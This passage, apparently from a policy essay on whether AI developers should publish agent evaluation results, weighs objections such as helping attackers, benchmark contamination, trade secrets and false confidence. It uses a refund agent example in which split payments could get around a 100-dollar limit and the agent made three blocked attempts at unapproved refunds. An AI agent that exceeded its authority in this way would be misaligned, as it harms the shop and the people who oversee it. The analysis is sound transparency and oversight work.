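The evidence from actual markets is mixed. Wan and colleagues found that the four companies that sell models mainly to businesses averaged 68 out of 100, more than double the average for companies that serve both businesses and consumers. They suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on a model's risks. But four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

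The pattern is reversed for agents. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 66% of the safety entries on agents for businesses, compared with 44% for chat agents. Developers of business agents tend to treat safety as data security and compliance certificates. Their customers may be asking for those certificates instead of test results, which would give developers an incentive to disclose the wrong information.

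Only seven of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 14 the year before, which also suggests that silence does companies little harm. One refused, saying that such openness was not appropriate for a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

Competition will probably lead vendors to publish results that help sell a product, such as capability scores. They are much less likely to publish error rates, failed release criteria or an agent's attempts to exceed its authority limit unless buyers make disclosure a condition of purchase or a law requires it.

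### Objections and partial disclosure

**Publication can help attackers.** The refund agent's card notes that the 100-dollar limit does not address split payments, so a dishonest customer who read it would know what to try. This risk is serious because an agent can act on a successful attack immediately. But it comes mostly from publishing the details of a weakness, and much less from publishing how often the agent failed. A developer can publish the failure rate, withhold the working attack, and disclose that the attack was withheld. *The Agent Incident Registry* takes a similar approach to incidents. It prints short excerpts and omits new exploit code, and it acknowledges that this reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

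Developers can also delay publication until they have fixed the weakness. The shop could test its payment system with split payments, fix any fault, and then publish what it found. A delay needs an end date, or the developer could extend it indefinitely. *Evaluation Cards* asks for a timeline of who received the results at each stage, which would make a long delay visible.

Companies can also use security as an excuse for withholding information. Eight of the 13 companies in the study by Wan and colleagues described how they protect their models from theft. Anthropic and Google were among them, though both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

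**Publishing test questions can make later scores misleading.** Developers may train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, so that scores no longer measure ability on new tasks. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data. With no data from Chatbot Arena, the model won 23.5% of comparisons on a test with similar questions. When 70% of the data came from Chatbot Arena, it won 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

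This is a good reason to keep live test items private, but not the scores. Keeping the items private does limit what outsiders can check, because they can't judge whether a question was fair without seeing it. A tester can publish a few sample items, release the rest when it retires the test, and let an independent reviewer see the current ones. Test makers can also insert "canaries", unique strings of text that help show whether a test has leaked into training data.

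**Results may reveal trade secrets.** Kuehnert and colleagues found that competition and legal risk made vendors less willing to disclose details. An agent's prompts, tools and control software can take a lot of work to develop, and a full trace may reveal all of them, whereas a count of failed runs reveals almost nothing a competitor could copy. IBM's score of 95 out of 100 shows that a company can disclose far more than most do, though IBM markets its models to businesses as trustworthy and may have less to lose than a company competing to have the most capable model.

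Legal liability is a harder problem than competition. Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing risks could make lawsuits more likely. Requiring every developer to publish would remove the competitive disadvantage of being the only one to do so, but plaintiffs could still use the results. Some of these lawsuits may be justified, since the developer may have known about the error that harmed the plaintiff.

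**Small developers may not be able to afford to publish results.** Wan and colleagues gave companies four weeks to prepare a report on 100 indicators, and one company declined because its team was too busy. But AI21 Labs and Writer, both start-ups, scored higher than Google, Meta and OpenAI, so small companies can still report well. Publishing the counts would cost the refund shop almost nothing because its harness already records them. The audit of the grader and the 259 additional tests are expensive, but the shop needs them for its own decision whether or not it publishes the results. It would be reasonable to ask small developers for a short summary and to require more only when their agents can cause serious harm.

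**Publication can create false confidence.** This objection bears directly on the argument from reliance, because people who trust a misleading document may make worse decisions than people who have none. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers and regulators may be reassured by documentation that covers only the model, when much of the risk comes from the tools and permissions around it. They also report that an outside firm tested HubSpot's agents for security weaknesses, and that HubSpot named the firm but did not publish the test methods or results.

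Scoring companies on their openness can make this worse. Casper and colleagues chose not to turn their Index into a scorecard, partly because developers could raise their scores with superficial disclosures. The coalition of public bodies that use the 23-question form also mainly checks whether a vendor has completed the form, not whether the answers are accurate. Checking disclosures more thoroughly is a better remedy than secrecy, because a company that publishes nothing can still advertise its agent as safe.

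Independent evaluators can do that checking without making everything public. A vetted evaluator can see the test items, traces and attack methods under a confidentiality agreement, then publish a conclusion. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes a less independent arrangement, in which Google DeepMind paid outside evaluators for their time and they chose their own methods, but the company's experts rated the severity of their findings and wrote the reports. Under such terms, the public gets the company's account of an independent test. The evaluator should be free to publish its own conclusion, and the company should be able to remove only hazardous or confidential details.

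Disclosing results privately to a regulator is another compromise, and many of the new laws and commitments depend on it. Partnership on AI, which reviewed the practices of 13 organizations, argues that private disclosures alone cannot create the trust that public ones do. Trust is hard to measure, but private disclosure also has a practical limit. A regulator can use a confidential report to stop a dangerous release, but a business choosing between two refund agents cannot read it.

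### What to publish and what to withhold

The case for publication is strongest for facts that outsiders need, cannot find out for themselves, and cannot easily misuse. The numbers of passed, failed and crashed runs meet all three conditions, and so do the reporting rule, the version tested and the identity of the tester. The number of versions and tests behind a published score should also be public, because without it nobody can tell how much of the score is luck. The shop's own card lacks this information.

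The case for publication is weakest for working attack methods, test items still in use and customers' messages. Most readers do not need them, and publishing them could do harm the developer cannot undo. A developer that withholds them should still list what it has withheld and why.

| Information about the refund agent | Case for publication | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|
| 900 passed, 60 failed and 40 crashed runs, with the reporting rule | Strong | Public |
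| System version, test dates and tester | Strong | Public |
| Grader audit and the corrected rate of 84.6% | Strong | Public, with its range |
| Number of versions and other tests tried | Strong once the shop publishes any score | Public; missing from the current card |
| No unapproved refunds paid, 3 attempts blocked | Strong | Public |
| Release criteria and decision | Strong | Public, including the criterion that the agent has not met |
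| Time needed to check a refund | Moderate, because it depends on the shop's clerks | Public, with the conditions of measurement |
| Ways around the 100-dollar limit | Strong for the fact that they are untested, weak for working methods | Details after the shop has fixed any fault |
| Full traces, prompts and tool settings | Moderate | Vetted evaluators; a few redacted samples for the public |
| The 200 test requests | Weak while the shop still uses them | Samples now, the rest after retirement |
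| Real customers' messages | Weakest | Private, unless the customers agree |
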